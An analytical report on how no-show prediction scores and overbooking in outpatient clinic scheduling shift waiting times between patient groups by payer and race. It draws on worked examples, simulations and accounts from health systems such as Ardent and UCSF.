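| Double-booked slot | Best order | Total wait | Overtime | Wait per attending Medicaid patient | Wait per attending privately insured patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | d and e; c; a; b | 42.6 min | 8.3 min | 11.9 min | 9.8 min |
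| 9:30 | a; d and e; c; b | 34.3 min | 9.3 min | 11.9 min | 5.1 min |
| 10:00 | a; b; d and e; c | 25.0 min | 10.3 min | 11.9 min | 0 min |
| 10:30 | a; b; c; d and e | 14.7 min | 14.7 min | 7.0 min | 0 min |

A collision at 10:30 delays only one patient, so total waiting falls to about 15 minutes. But no one is scheduled after d and e, so the clinician can't use a later no-show to catch up, and every collision leads to overtime. A collision at 9:00 can delay everyone, but it leads to overtime only if all five patients come.

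The best slot to double-book depends on the weights. Idle time and overtime rise and fall together here, so only the sum of their weights matters. If that sum is less than about 2.3 times the weight on waiting, the best slot is 10:30. Between 2.3 and 9 times, it is 10:00, and above 9 times, it is 9:00. With these show probabilities, 9:30 is never the only best choice, although it ties with 9:00 and 10:00 at exactly 9 times.

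The optimizer would double-book the 10:00 slot with the lowest weights that Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi test (1 for waiting, 1 for idle time and 1.5 for overtime), and the 9:00 slot with their two higher settings. Armony and colleagues report a similar tendency in Zacharias and Pinedo's numerical solutions, which overbook more toward the beginning of the day, double-book only some of the slots and put no more than a couple of patients in each. *A carve-out model for primary care appointment scheduling* also finds that the best schedule for a clinic that keeps some slots open for same-day requests depends on the no-show rate and the ratio of overtime cost to waiting cost.

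In all four schedules, d and e share the slot. The weights change how long patients wait and how much of the delay reaches the privately insured, but not which pair is best to double-book. Putting more weight on waiting can widen the gap between Medicaid and privately insured patients. With a high weight, the clinic would double the last slot, where Medicaid patients wait seven minutes on average and privately insured patients don't wait at all. With a very low weight, it would double the first slot, where everyone waits longer but the gap is only two minutes.

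### Threshold rules

Many clinics can use a simple cutoff instead of a full optimizer to decide which appointments to double-book. *Patient no-show predictive model development using multiple data sources* describes such a rule, based on 104,799 visits by 7,988 patients. A logistic regression scores each appointment using data that include insurance information, and an algorithm finds the cutoff score. The clinic treats patients above the cutoff as no-shows and books a second patient into each of their slots. The researchers compared this rule with two common overbooking methods on waiting, idle time, overtime and total cost.

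A cutoff can follow from the same weights as the schedule cost. Suppose that the last slot of the day holds one patient, who will come with probability p, and the clinic is thinking of adding another. If the first patient stays away, the added patient saves the clinician 30 idle minutes. If both come, one of them waits 30 minutes and the clinician works 30 minutes late. Adding the patient lowers the expected cost when

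(1 − p) × w₂ > p × (w₁ + w₃)

With weights of 1 for waiting, 5 for idle time and 7.5 for overtime, the optimizer double-books the last slot only if the first patient booked in it has a no-show probability above 63%. In earlier slots, the cutoff also depends on how likely patients in later slots are to come.

A threshold rule doesn't depend on the added patient's own show probability, so it doesn't necessarily put two unreliable patients together. The slot is double-booked because the first patient has a high no-show score, but the second may be anyone who wants that time. This probably makes the gap between payers smaller than under an optimizer that pairs the least reliable patients, but it also makes collisions more frequent. A patient with a 70% chance of missing the visit and one with a 10% chance will both come 27% of the time, compared with 9% for two patients who each have a 70% chance.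 When both come, the front desk has to decide whom the clinician sees first and therefore which of them waits.

### Booking as patients call

In the five-patient example, the clinic knew all its patients before it assigned any times, but clinics usually have to give patients a time while they are still on the phone. In *A stochastic overbooking model for outpatient clinical scheduling with no-shows* (2008), the scheduler assigns each caller a slot during the call and can't move the appointment afterward. Zeng and colleagues explain that this model accepts or rejects each caller based only on whether the objective would rise or fall. For the same situation, Zacharias and Pinedo offer a heuristic (a rule that gives good but not always optimal schedules) that assigns each caller to one of the remaining slots.

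Under sequential booking, a patient's slot depends less on their score, because it also depends on when they call. Suppose patients a, c, d and e already have the 9:00, 9:30, 10:00 and 10:30 slots when b calls. b has private insurance and a 90% chance of coming. With the clinic's weights of 1, 5 and 7.5, the best slot for b is 9:30, with c. There is a 63% chance that both will come, and if the clinic then sees the patient who booked first, b waits.

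Now suppose that e is the last to call, after a, c, b and d have taken the four slots in that order. The optimizer's best choice for e is also 9:30 with c. Booking early didn't protect c from a shared slot, because c's low show probability made that slot the best one to double-book. The effect of sequential booking on waits by payer also depends on who tends to call early, which a clinic could check in its booking records.

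Even when a clinic has all the names in advance, finding the best schedule is difficult. Zeng and colleagues prove that if all patients have the same show probability, a search that keeps making small improvements will reach the best possible schedule. When show probabilities differ, the search can stop at a schedule that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists. Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi find exact solutions for sessions of up to 14 patients, but their model takes the order of patients as given and chooses only the times. In their simulated sessions, accounting for how no-show risk varies by patient and time of day cut total cost by 67% on average. That gives clinics a strong incentive to use individual scores, although the figure comes from simulated patients with no-show rates between 0% and 30%.

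### A scheduler that learns by trial and error

*Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Amalina and An, March 2026) describes a newer kind of scheduler that learns through trial and error (reinforcement learning). The program makes many decisions in a simulated clinic, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts toward decisions that produce higher rewards. It handles one booking request at a time and decides whether to give the patient a slot alone, double-book them or reject the request.

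The reward has three parts, and none of them is waiting time. One part rewards slots in which exactly one patient turns up. Another rewards double-booked slots that avoid a collision. The last, which Amalina and An call attendance balance, rewards slots in which the expected number of patients is close to one:

attendance balance = 1 − |expected number of patients − 1|

Two patients with show probabilities of 0.5 have an expected attendance of one, so a slot with both of them gets the full score of 1. Two patients with show probabilities of 0.9 have an expected attendance of 1.8 and score only 0.2, while either of them alone would score 0.9. This part of the reward therefore favors double-booking unreliable patients and giving reliable ones their own slots. Amalina and An analyzed the trained program's decisions and found that a high no-show score increased double-booking more than any other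 factor.

They tested ten versions, each with different weights on the three parts, in a simulation based on 101,532 appointments from 2018 at a large health care provider in the Middle East. About 40% of the simulated patients missed their appointments. With single-booking, exactly one patient attended in 64% of slots. Threshold rules with cutoffs between 50% and 90% raised this to 68–71%, and nine of the ten trained versions reached 76–79%. The tenth, which was rewarded only for avoiding collisions, did no better than single-booking. The two best versions overall put the most weight on attendance balance.

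Amalina and An didn't model what happens after patients arrive, so they report no waiting times. They also didn't compare groups of patients or include any measure of fairness, although Samorani and colleagues had already built schedulers that do both. The variables they list don't include payer or race, but their no-show model uses language and past no-shows, which could act as proxies.

The simulation also favors the scheduler. It decides at random whether each patient comes, using the no-show probability that the model predicted, so the predictions are correct by construction. Amalina and An tested small errors by shifting all the predictions by 3% or 5%, and found that overestimating no-show risk did more harm than underestimating it because it led to too much double-booking. The errors in the Fort Worth test of Epic's model were much larger. Double-booking made fuller use of the occupied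 slots, but it didn't get any more patients an appointment, because every version, like single-booking, scheduled all of the roughly 1,378 requests in each two-week run.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The five-patient example assumes that patients are punctual, that visits last exactly as long as the slot, and that patients miss appointments independently of one another. Researchers often make similar assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable. Keşrit and colleagues make this point about punctuality, which Zeng and colleagues also assume, although they let visit lengths vary.

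Relaxing the assumption about visit lengths changes how long patients wait more than it changes which group waits longer. If every visit took 20 minutes in a 30-minute slot, a collision at 9:30 would delay one of the two patients by 20 minutes and c by 10, and the clinician would catch up before b's appointment at 10:30. In the original schedule, the average wait would fall to 6.3 minutes for attending Medicaid patients and to zero for the privately insured, so the gap would shrink from 6.8 to 6.3 minutes. If visit lengths varied at random, some patients in single-booked slots would also wait, which would make the effect of double-booking harder to notice.

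If d is on time and e arrives 15 minutes late, e waits 15 minutes in the clinic instead of 30, but c's delay is unchanged. A late patient with a slot to themselves leaves the clinician idle and can delay everyone who follows. Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi allow arrival times to differ by patient and by time of day, and find that this lowers total cost by 12% on average. Their patients arrive about 10 minutes early on average, so this figure may not apply to a clinic where many people come late.

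Independence is probably the least realistic of the three assumptions. Snow or a bus strike keeps many patients away at once, and on a day without such problems, more of them come than their individual scores suggest. If the attendance of d and e had a correlation of 0.2, they would both come 53% of the time instead of 49%. Patients who depend on the same bus line are more likely to be absent or present together than patients who drive. An optimizer that assumes independence will then underestimate how often patients in a shared slot both come.

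The optimizer also treats the scores as correct. If all five patients really had a show probability of 0.78, but the model wrongly gave the Medicaid patients 0.7 and the privately insured patients 0.9, the clinic would still book a in the first slot, d and e in the second, c in the third and b in the fourth. Attending Medicaid patients would wait an average of 13.9 minutes, and attending privately insured patients 7.1 minutes.

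Finally, the examples assume that the clinic can give patients whatever time suits the schedule. Keşrit and colleagues state this assumption, while Faridimehr and colleagues assume that a clinic can't refuse the time a patient wants, because the patient would go elsewhere. If patients insist on particular times, the optimizer can't freely pair d with e, but it can still decide whose slot should take a second patient.

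## What simulations and working clinics show

The five-patient example explains why an optimizer would make some patients wait longer, but its show probabilities are invented. Samorani and colleagues used a real clinic's records and concluded that standard predictive overbooking would make the clinic's Black patients wait about 30% longer than its other patients. Some press accounts have presented this projection as an observed difference. Health systems that use no-show scores have published little that could confirm or contradict the figure. Marshfield and Ardent Health, a hospital company, both use scores to overbook, but neither has reported how long different groups of patients wait.

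### How researchers arrived at the 30% gap

Samorani and colleagues published their study online in 2021 and in print in 2022. It used data on about 40,000 appointments at a large outpatient clinic on the East Coast, according to Jercich's *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*. About 60% of the clinic's patients were white, 30% Black and 10% from other groups, according to Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc when this scheduling algorithm* (2023). Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss an appointment.

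Shanklin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original study, write that the patients' show probabilities were based partly on the appointment and the patient's record, such as the day of the week and past no-shows. The probabilities were also based on socioeconomic information, including zip code, marital status and employment status.

An optimizer then used these probabilities to find the lowest-cost schedules, which put Black patients in undesirable slots disproportionately often. The researchers measured the effect as the percentage difference between the average waits of Black and non-Black patients. A 30% gap could mean waiting 13 minutes instead of 10, or 39 minutes instead of 30.

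The gap is much smaller than in the five-patient example, where attending Medicaid patients waited more than twice as long as privately insured ones. In that example, every Medicaid patient had a lower show probability than every privately insured patient. In a real clinic, different groups' scores overlap, so many Black patients get good slots and some white patients get bad ones. This overlap is probably the main reason the gap is smaller, although the clinic's sessions and the weights in its schedule cost would also affect the gap.

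Two further results indicate that the individual scores cause the gap. When the researchers gave every patient the clinic's average show probability, the gap disappeared, because the optimizer no longer had any reason to treat one patient differently from another. When they kept individual scores but removed the socioeconomic inputs, a gap of 10% remained. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the remainder to past no-shows, which still correlate with race. (Samorani and colleagues also tested changes to the optimizer's objective.)

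### Calculated waits and press accounts

The 30% figure almost certainly describes waits that a computer calculated for simulated schedules, although the appointment records were real. Samorani and colleagues attribute the longer waits to "state-of-the-art scheduling systems" and do not mention the clinic's own scheduling practice in their summary of the results. Shanklin and colleagues report separate results for five scheduling methods and call the comparisons experiments. A clinic can book a given set of appointments in only one way, so nobody could have timed the waits under all five methods.

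The publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), made this less clear. Its opening sentence attributes the 30% figure to "research studies" and applies it to doctors' offices and other health care facilities in general, so a reader would reasonably conclude that several teams had timed patients in several places.

Healthcare Brew went further two years later, writing that an algorithm "used by a large specialty clinic" had forced Black patients to wait up to 30% longer. Samorani and colleagues describe the clinic as the case that motivated their work, which doesn't mean that it ran the algorithm. Their figure is an average of about 30%, so "up to" is also wrong. Healthcare Brew dates the study to between 2019 and 2021, but these are probably the years of the first public draft and of online publication. At least the appointments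 in the first draft must be older.

People close to the research have also described it in ways that are easy to misread. Co-author Linda Goler Blount headed the Black Women's Health Imperative, and BWHI (2019) announced that Black patients in a large specialty clinic "were more likely to be overbooked than white patients." This probably refers to the schedules the method produced. In a university interview about the work of Samorani and colleagues, co-author Shannon Harris said that their initial analyses had found differences in waiting times between Black and white patients, but she did not say whether anyone had timed those waits. The published results show, at most, that Black patients at this clinic would wait about 30% longer, on average, if it adopted standard predictive overbooking.

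Calculating waits instead of timing them lets researchers change the scheduling method while keeping the patients the same, so any change in the gap comes from the method. In a working clinic, Black patients might also wait longer because their clinicians run late more often or because the front desk treats them worse, and timing the waits alone couldn't separate these causes from the effect of the scheduling method.

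A calculation includes only what the researchers put into it. If a receptionist moves a waiting patient ahead, or a clinician refuses a suggested double-booking, the actual gap will differ from the calculated one. Patients may also change their behavior. Samorani's earlier summary of the same research, *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, suggests that long waits may make patients less engaged and lead to more no-shows. Those no-shows would lower the patients' show probabilities the next time the clinic updated its model, and the gap would grow. This is plausible, but a schedule calculated from one set of past records can't test it.

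### Replications and later tests

No independent team appears to have repeated the calculation with another clinic's records. Samorani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to measure racial disparity in appointment scheduling. Shanklin and colleagues repeated those results in a 2022 article as part of an ethical argument, but added no new evidence about waits. The editorial board of the journal that published the Samorani study gave it a 2023 best paper award for its contribution to the theory and practice of operations management. The award reflects experts' judgment of the work's quality and doesn't show how large the gap would be at other clinics.

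The direction of the result should hold in many clinics, because the optimizer produces it whenever one group has lower show probabilities. The size is much less certain. The gap in waits would probably be smaller in a clinic where attendance differs less between groups, or one that overbooks only a few patients a day. Amalina and An's 2026 simulation did not include waiting times, so it can't be used for a second estimate.

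### A projection from Los Angeles

The researchers at the VA endoscopy clinic in Los Angeles came closer to a working system, because they scored real appointments every week before the patients were due. But they only projected the effect of predictive overbooking, which they expected to raise the clinic's capacity use from 62% to 97%.

In *Preventing Patient Absenteeism*, patients attended 888 of 1,426 appointments (62%), and the model flagged 494 appointments as likely no-shows. The projection can be reconstructed by adding one patient for each flagged appointment and counting all of them as attending, which gives 1,382 patients, or 97% of 1,426. It therefore leaves out no-shows among the added patients. If they had missed their visits at the same rate as everyone else, the clinic would have reached only about 84%.

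The added patients might have been more reliable than average, since the researchers had in mind people willing to be seen promptly. But patients need time to prepare for a colonoscopy, and the researchers acknowledged that too few were available at short notice to fill all the projected openings, so the 97% figure is best read as an upper limit.

The researchers measured only how accurately the model predicted attendance and did not measure how long patients waited. They also couldn't examine differences by insurance, because the patients were veterans who regularly received their care from the VA.

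Even so, their results suggest who would have waited longer if the clinic had used the scores to choose which patients share a slot. Race and ethnicity were not significant predictors of attendance at this clinic, so a racial gap might have been small. Patients with mood or substance use disorders were less likely to come, so they would more often have had high scores. In comparisons that ignored other traits, veterans whose care the VA funded partly because of a service-related injury were more likely to attend. Attendance therefore varied with the basis for coverage even within one public system, although this difference did not remain in the final model.

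### Overbooking at Marshfield and Ardent

Shour and colleagues report that Marshfield, a health system with more than 1,600 providers and over 60 locations, uses its model in practice to recommend extra bookings. The staff who developed the overbooking rule worked with managers to choose the cutoff score and the daily maximum of two extra bookings per provider, to keep the number of extra patients practical.

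In the test data, the rule would have added fewer bookings than patients missed. The model flagged about 24% of appointments. One extra booking for every six of these would come to about 4% of all appointments, and the daily maximum would reduce the number further. Patients missed 6% of appointments, so even if every extra patient came, the clinics as a whole would not see more people than they had originally booked. Individual sessions could still run late, because the missed appointments and extra bookings would not always fall at the same time.

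Shour and colleagues do not specify which slot an extra patient should get, which affects who waits. If staff double-book the slot of someone with a high no-show score, the wait falls on that person, the added patient or whoever comes next. If staff add the patient at the end of the morning, anyone with a late appointment in that session may be delayed. Because Marshfield's scores use insurance codes, double-booking by score could make waits differ by insurance. If patients are added at the end of the morning instead, any difference would depend mostly on who tends to get late appointments.

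Shour and colleagues report the model's accuracy and describe early feedback from clinicians and administrators as broadly positive. They leave waiting times, patient satisfaction, revenue and staff acceptance to later publications, so they do not report how long patients waited, either overall or by group.

Shour and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Huang and Hanauer used no-show predictions from a pediatric clinic for overbooking and reduced patients' waiting time by 6–8%. An overall average would not show whether waits differ by insurance status. If most patients wait less, the average can improve even while a smaller group waits longer.

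Ardent Health is the clearest documented example of a company that uses each appointment's no-show score to decide where to double-book. It operates 30 hospitals and more than 200 care sites in six states. Its manager of operational analytics contributed to an account published by MGMA, so the account is well informed but not independent. In July 2022, no-show rates in Ardent's markets ranged from 7% to as high as 18% in some specialties, despite reminders, online scheduling and phone calls the day before. Its clinicians already overbooked patients, but they didn't use a model to choose the slots.

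Since August 2023, Ardent has used Epic's no-show model to choose which slots to overbook. The software shows a no-show probability next to each appointment, and staff book additional patients into slots where it is high. Ardent advises other organizations to have clinicians agree to the slots that staff may overbook each day and promise to see both patients if both arrive. That promise keeps patients from being sent home, but one of the two still has to wait.

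MGMA calls the Epic model a "black-box algorithm". A receptionist can see an appointment's high score without knowing whether the patient's insurance contributed to it. Ardent also warns that clinics record late cancellations differently, so a patient's score could depend partly on how the clinic records them.

Ardent built an internal report that compares overbooking in slots with predicted no-shows to all overbooking, including overbooking done without the model. The published account describes the model as superior to random overbooking but gives no numbers from the report and no figures for attendance, in-clinic waits or differences between patient groups. If the model overestimates risk for high-scoring patients at Ardent, as its first version did in Fort Worth, both patients in a double-booked slot will arrive more often than the scores suggest.

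### Why UCSF used the scores only for outreach

The University of California San Francisco (UCSF) considered using Epic's model to overbook and decided against it. Its health system was losing about 250,000 appointment slots a year. Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina described the decision in a January 2020 post on the *Health Affairs* blog, *Discrimination By Artificial Intelligence In A Commercial Electronic Health Record*.

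HealthLeaders reports that Murray's team found the model's inputs included ethnicity, financial class, religion and body mass index. Financial class means the payer category, so a patient's insurance could affect the score directly. The team worried that overbooking with these scores would take resources away from already disadvantaged patients. Murray was also concerned that a rushed clinician who sees two people in a slot meant for one may give both worse care, a harm that waiting times would not reflect.

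The team rebuilt the model without the personal characteristics, using the time of day, the day of the week, how far ahead patients had booked, and each patient's past no-shows. Murray said it performed essentially as well as Epic's. This is evidence that a clinic can remove insurance from a no-show model with little loss of accuracy, although HealthLeaders gives no figures for either version.

But the team did not consider the rebuilt model safe for overbooking. A patient who can't get time off work will have more past no-shows, so the new scores could still vary with income. *Study: AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives a second example from the team's report. A patient with obesity who has difficulty moving may make the effort to arrive on time and then find the slot overbooked.

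UCSF therefore used the scores only to help patients attend, through reminders, other outreach and rides. A patient wrongly predicted to miss an appointment then gets an unnecessary call, whereas with double-booking they may have to wait. Patients with high scores also get extra help, so those with unreliable transport may benefit from a prediction that would otherwise have put them in a double-booked slot.

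The health system tried this in 12 departments, and no-show rates fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before. It is unclear from the accounts whether this means 9% of the earlier rate or nine percentage points. The first is more likely, since Murray called the improvement modest. If so, a no-show rate of 20% would have fallen to about 18%. Neither account mentions a comparison group, so other changes over the same year could explain part of the fall. Nobody reported in-clinic waits, though using the scores this way could not directly lengthen them.

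Murray later said that Epic had also improved its model, according to HealthLeaders, which does not describe the changes. Neither that account nor the one in Becker's Hospital Review includes a reply from Epic. The model still seems to use insurance, since Blalock and colleagues listed insurance type among its inputs in 2026.

### How many hospitals use such models

The latest federal figures come from a 2024 survey of US hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 67% used it to help with scheduling, up from 51% in 2023. Since 71% of all hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, about 48% of all hospitals used it for scheduling, compared with about 34% a year earlier. Newer figures should follow, because the American Hospital Association (2026) still asks about AI in its annual survey.

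The survey's broad scheduling category includes, as examples, predicting no-shows and predicting "block utilization", which usually means how fully surgeons use the operating-room time reserved for them. A hospital could count toward the 48% if it only forecasts operating-room use or only phones patients with high no-show scores, so the proportion that double-books by individual score must be lower, possibly much lower. The survey does not cover independent medical practices, community health centers, or federal hospitals such as those of the VA.

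In 2024, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI reported that they had checked at least some of their models for bias, and 57% reported that they had checked most or all of them. The survey's example was checking whether false positives are equally common among patients of different races. For a no-show model, a false positive is a patient whom the model flags as a likely no-show but who attends, and who may then have to wait if the clinic double-booked the slot.

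Running this check by payer would expose the gap in the made-up clinic whose model was equally accurate for Medicaid and privately insured patients. But the survey doesn't record which models hospitals checked, what they found, or whether they compared patients by insurance.

It is also unknown how often staff override a suggested double-booking, and neither Marshfield nor Ardent has published an override rate. Marshfield could calculate one by comparing the extra bookings its software recommends with those staff make, and Ardent's internal report already contains much of the necessary information. A clinician who refuses most suggestions would keep the gap in waits small whatever the optimizer recommends. If clinicians refuse mainly to protect patients they know well, newer patients would get more of the shared slots.

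## When a no-show score acts as a ranking by insurer

Samorani and colleagues calculated a 30% gap in waiting time between Black patients and other patients. One way to extend this to insurance is to use the overlap between race and payer. In the 152,336 outpatient visits in *Payments to Physician Practices*, Medicaid was the only insurance for 30.0% of visits by Hispanic patients, 23.2% of visits by Black patients and 9.1% of visits by white patients. Black patients therefore made about 23% of the Medicaid visits and 13% of the rest. If Black patients waited 30% longer than everyone else and payer had no separate effect, Medicaid patients would wait only about 3% longer than other patients.

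A larger gap in waits could only arise if no-show scores differed by insurer. They probably do, since Medicaid patients in Kansas City missed cardiology visits at nearly twice the rate of Blue Cross patients. But nobody appears to have calculated how long patients with each type of insurance would wait as a result.

### Indirect and deliberate priority

An indirect priority rule is an ordering of patients that follows a trait, such as payer, that the system never explicitly ranks by. It arises when average no-show scores differ by payer and the clinic uses the scores to assign the better slots. A clinic that uses the scores only to choose whom to phone has no such rule, however much the scores differ.

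Clinics also openly sort patients by payer. *Access to Dermatological Appointments Based on Insurance Types in Hawaiʻi* reports that 34% of the dermatology practices taking new patients accepted Medicaid and 95% accepted private insurance. In Germany, researchers called 189 practices for *Waiting times for elective treatments according to insurance status* and excluded 13 that served only privately insured patients.

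In the five-patient example, giving more weight to privately insured patients' waiting time can produce the same schedule as using show probabilities that differ by insurance. Suppose the combined weight on idle time and overtime is 5, and every patient's waiting time has a weight of 1. With show probabilities of 0.9 for privately insured patients and 0.7 for Medicaid patients, the optimizer books the two privately insured patients at 9:00 and 9:30, two Medicaid patients together at 10:00, and the third at 10:30. The optimizer produces the same schedule if all five patients have a show probability of 0.78 but the clinic doubles the weight on privately insured patients' waiting time. Privately insured patients never wait in either case. Medicaid patients who attend wait an average of 12 minutes in the first case and 14 minutes in the second.

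Someone at the clinic or the vendor has to enter a payer weight, and anyone who reads the settings can find it. A no-show score can rank patients by insurer without such a setting or any intention to favor anyone. But under a score, a Medicaid patient who never misses a visit may get a good slot that they would not get under a payer weight, and a privately insured patient who often misses visits may have to share a slot.

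### A threshold example

The effect of an indirect rule depends on how many patients of each payer the model flags as likely no-shows. In a made-up clinic, 30 of every 100 patients are on Medicaid. The model flags 40% of the Medicaid patients and 15% of the others, and the clinic double-books everyone it flags. Flagged patients miss 35% of their visits, and unflagged patients miss 10%, whatever their insurance. For 1,000 patients with one appointment each, the numbers are:

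| | Medicaid | Other payers |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 700 |
| Flagged patients | 120 | 105 |
| Flagged patients who attend | 78 | 68 |
| Unflagged patients who attend | 162 | 536 |
| Share of attending patients who were flagged | 33% | 11% |

Medicaid covers 30% of the clinic's patients but 53% of those the model flags. Of the 225 flagged patients, 146 (65%) attend and risk having to wait. Among patients who attend, those on Medicaid are almost three times as likely as the others to be in a double-booked slot.

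If flagged patients who attend wait 20 minutes on average and everyone else waits 10, Medicaid patients wait an average of 13.3 minutes and the others 11.1, a gap of 19%. The size of the gap depends on these invented waits, and a real collision may also delay unflagged patients later in the session.

The model's flags follow payer only loosely. In a random pair of one Medicaid patient and one other patient, the model would have flagged only the Medicaid patient 34% of the time, only the other patient 9% of the time, and both or neither 57% of the time. A patient would be unlikely to notice the pattern by comparing notes with one other patient.

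### Timed waits by payer

*Outpatient Office Wait Times and Quality of Care for Medicaid Patients* (Oostrom, Einav and Finkelstein, 2017) provides the best evidence on actual waits by payer. It covers 21.4 million visits in 2013 to 2,581 practices that used the same records software. They measured the wait from the scheduled time, or from check-in if that was later, until a staff member first typed or clicked in the intake part of the record. This leaves out any further wait in the examination room.

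Most waits were short, with a median of 4.6 minutes for Medicaid patients and 4.1 minutes for the privately insured. The share of visits with a wait of more than 20 minutes was 18.0% for Medicaid, 16.3% for private insurance and 19.5% for self-pay patients. The gap between Medicaid and private insurance changed when the researchers compared similar patients and appointments, and then patients of the same practice or clinician. The appendix by Oostrom and colleagues also separates patients who arrived on time from those who arrived late:

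| Extra share of Medicaid patients waiting over 20 minutes | All | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.7 points | 0.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Similar patients and appointments | 3.4 points | 2.2 points | 5.4 points |
| Also at the same practice | 1.5 points | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Also with the same clinician | 0.9 points | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |

More than half of the adjusted gap comes from differences between practices, which scheduling within one practice could not cause. The 0.9-point gap among patients of the same clinician is the most relevant to overbooking. It is small but statistically clear, and it means Medicaid patients were about 6% more likely than privately insured patients to wait more than 20 minutes.

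Predictive overbooking probably explains little of even this gap. The data are from 2013, ten years before Ardent began to overbook with Epic's scores, so they mostly describe offices without such a system. Oostrom and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Offices may have seen privately insured patients ahead of Medicaid patients, or the Medicaid patients may have had appointments on days that ran late. Medicaid patients arrived late somewhat more often, so a day with many of them could fall behind schedule, and even those who came on time could wait longer.

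Medicaid patients also waited longer relative to privately insured patients in states where Medicaid paid less relative to private insurers. Clinics may have deliberately favored better-paying patients, but the comparison between states did not hold the practice constant, and Oostrom and colleagues suggest that higher fees may instead give Medicaid patients access to better practices. They also caution that the differences may reflect income or other traits rather than insurance itself.

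Waits also differ by insurance status where nobody books an appointment. In the emergency department data used in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, uninsured patients waited at least 30 minutes in 52.3% of visits, compared with 46.7% for insured patients. The gap was reversed at a Hanoi hospital in 2015, where insured patients waited an average of 51 minutes and uninsured patients 40, according to *Patient waiting time in the outpatient clinic at a central surgical hospital*.

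No published study appears to combine patients' payer, no-show scores and measured waits in one data set. Oostrom and colleagues had data on payers and waits but not on scores or double-booking, while Agovi and colleagues had data on scores and attendance but not on waits. The claim that predictive overbooking makes Medicaid patients wait longer is therefore an inference from separate evidence.

### Waits by income

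*Disparities in Time Spent Seeking Medical Care in the United States* (Ray, Chari and colleagues, 2015) used a national survey of how people spend their time. Unemployed patients spent an average of 94 minutes at the clinic, including waiting and care, compared with 72 for those with the highest hourly incomes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Unemployed, minority patients face longer wait, travel times for care*. The Harvard Gazette (2015) reports that all groups spent the same 20 minutes with the physician, so the extra time was probably waiting and paperwork. These patients went to different clinics, so the survey can't show whether any one clinic made its poorer patients wait longer.

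McIntyre, Marschner and colleagues (2023) found no such difference in Sydney. For *Impact of Socio-demographic Characteristics on Time in Outpatient Cardiology Clinics*, they examined the records of 22,367 patients at three public hospitals, where patients generally do not pay. After adjusting for the clinic, type of visit and source of referral, they found that patients from poorer areas spent no longer at the clinic than others. They suggest that this may be because the clinics saw patients in order of arrival and did not classify them as public or private.

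Two studies at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto examined both no-shows and long waits. Taheri-Shirazi, Namdar and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging*, analyzed about 74,000 appointments, mostly for MRI and ultrasound scans. Families missed 3.6% of them, and about 19% of those who were not late waited more than an hour. The odds ratios below are above 1 where a trait went with more no-shows or more long waits, and below 1 where it went with fewer:

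| Trait | No-show | Wait over one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income in the postal code | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| More single caregivers in the postal code | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| More non-English speakers in the postal code | 1.16 | 0.88 |
| Greater distance from the hospital | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| Older child | 1.38 | 1.21 |

If no-show risk had indirectly set priority, groups with more no-shows should also have had more long waits. This was true of families from poorer areas, but families from areas with more single caregivers or non-English speakers had more no-shows and fewer long waits.

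Taheri-Shirazi and colleagues do not say that the hospital double-booked patients by no-show score, so their results don't test predictive overbooking. The results do show that a difference in no-shows isn't a substitute for measuring the difference in waits. The income figures are also postal-code averages, and the study has no payer variable.

### A possible cycle

Overbooking could widen the gap over time if patients who have a long wait or a rushed visit skip the next appointment, get higher no-show scores and are double-booked again.

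The link between a missed visit and a higher score has the best evidence. Past no-shows are usually the strongest predictor, and *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times*, the 2025 follow-up at SickKids, also ranks them among the more important inputs. At a clinic that works as Ardent does, a higher score leads by design to another double-booking. Patients in shared slots should wait longer, because when both arrive, one has to wait for the other, but no published wait times confirm this.

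The idea that a long wait makes patients miss their next visit is conjecture. Samorani and colleagues only suggest it, and the 2025 SickKids study states that long waits can discourage patients from returning but did not measure this. A rushed visit might matter more than a long wait. Taheri-Shirazi and colleagues cite a survey of 5,000 patients in which time with the doctor mattered more than time in the waiting room. But no published figures show whether double-booked visits are shorter.

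Even if long waits discourage patients, the cycle need not keep pushing no-show rates up. Suppose a patient would normally miss 30% of visits, and the clinic always double-books them with someone who attends 65% of the time. When both come, each is equally likely to have the long wait. If a long wait raised the patient's risk of missing the next visit by ten percentage points, their no-show rate would settle at about 32%. The increase is small because the patient would have a long wait at only about 22% of appointments. A stronger reaction would raise the rate further, and some patients might leave the clinic.

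Overbooking may also reduce no-shows, because it gives patients earlier appointments and they are less likely to miss visits booked at short notice. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

A patient can also keep getting bad slots even if long waits don't discourage them from attending. Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* imagines an hourly worker who misses a checkup because they can't get time off. The absence on their record is enough for the clinic to double-book their next appointment, and when they attend, the wait turns two unpaid hours off work into three.

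### Who should bear the risk

A clinic that overbooks has to decide who is most likely to wait if too many patients come. Defenders of predictive overbooking argue that it should be the patients most likely to miss their visits. In their view, these patients create the need for overbooking, and a patient who always attends shouldn't have to wait because others often don't. Pairing the least reliable patients also keeps total waiting down, and in the five-patient example it even shortened the Medicaid patients' waits.

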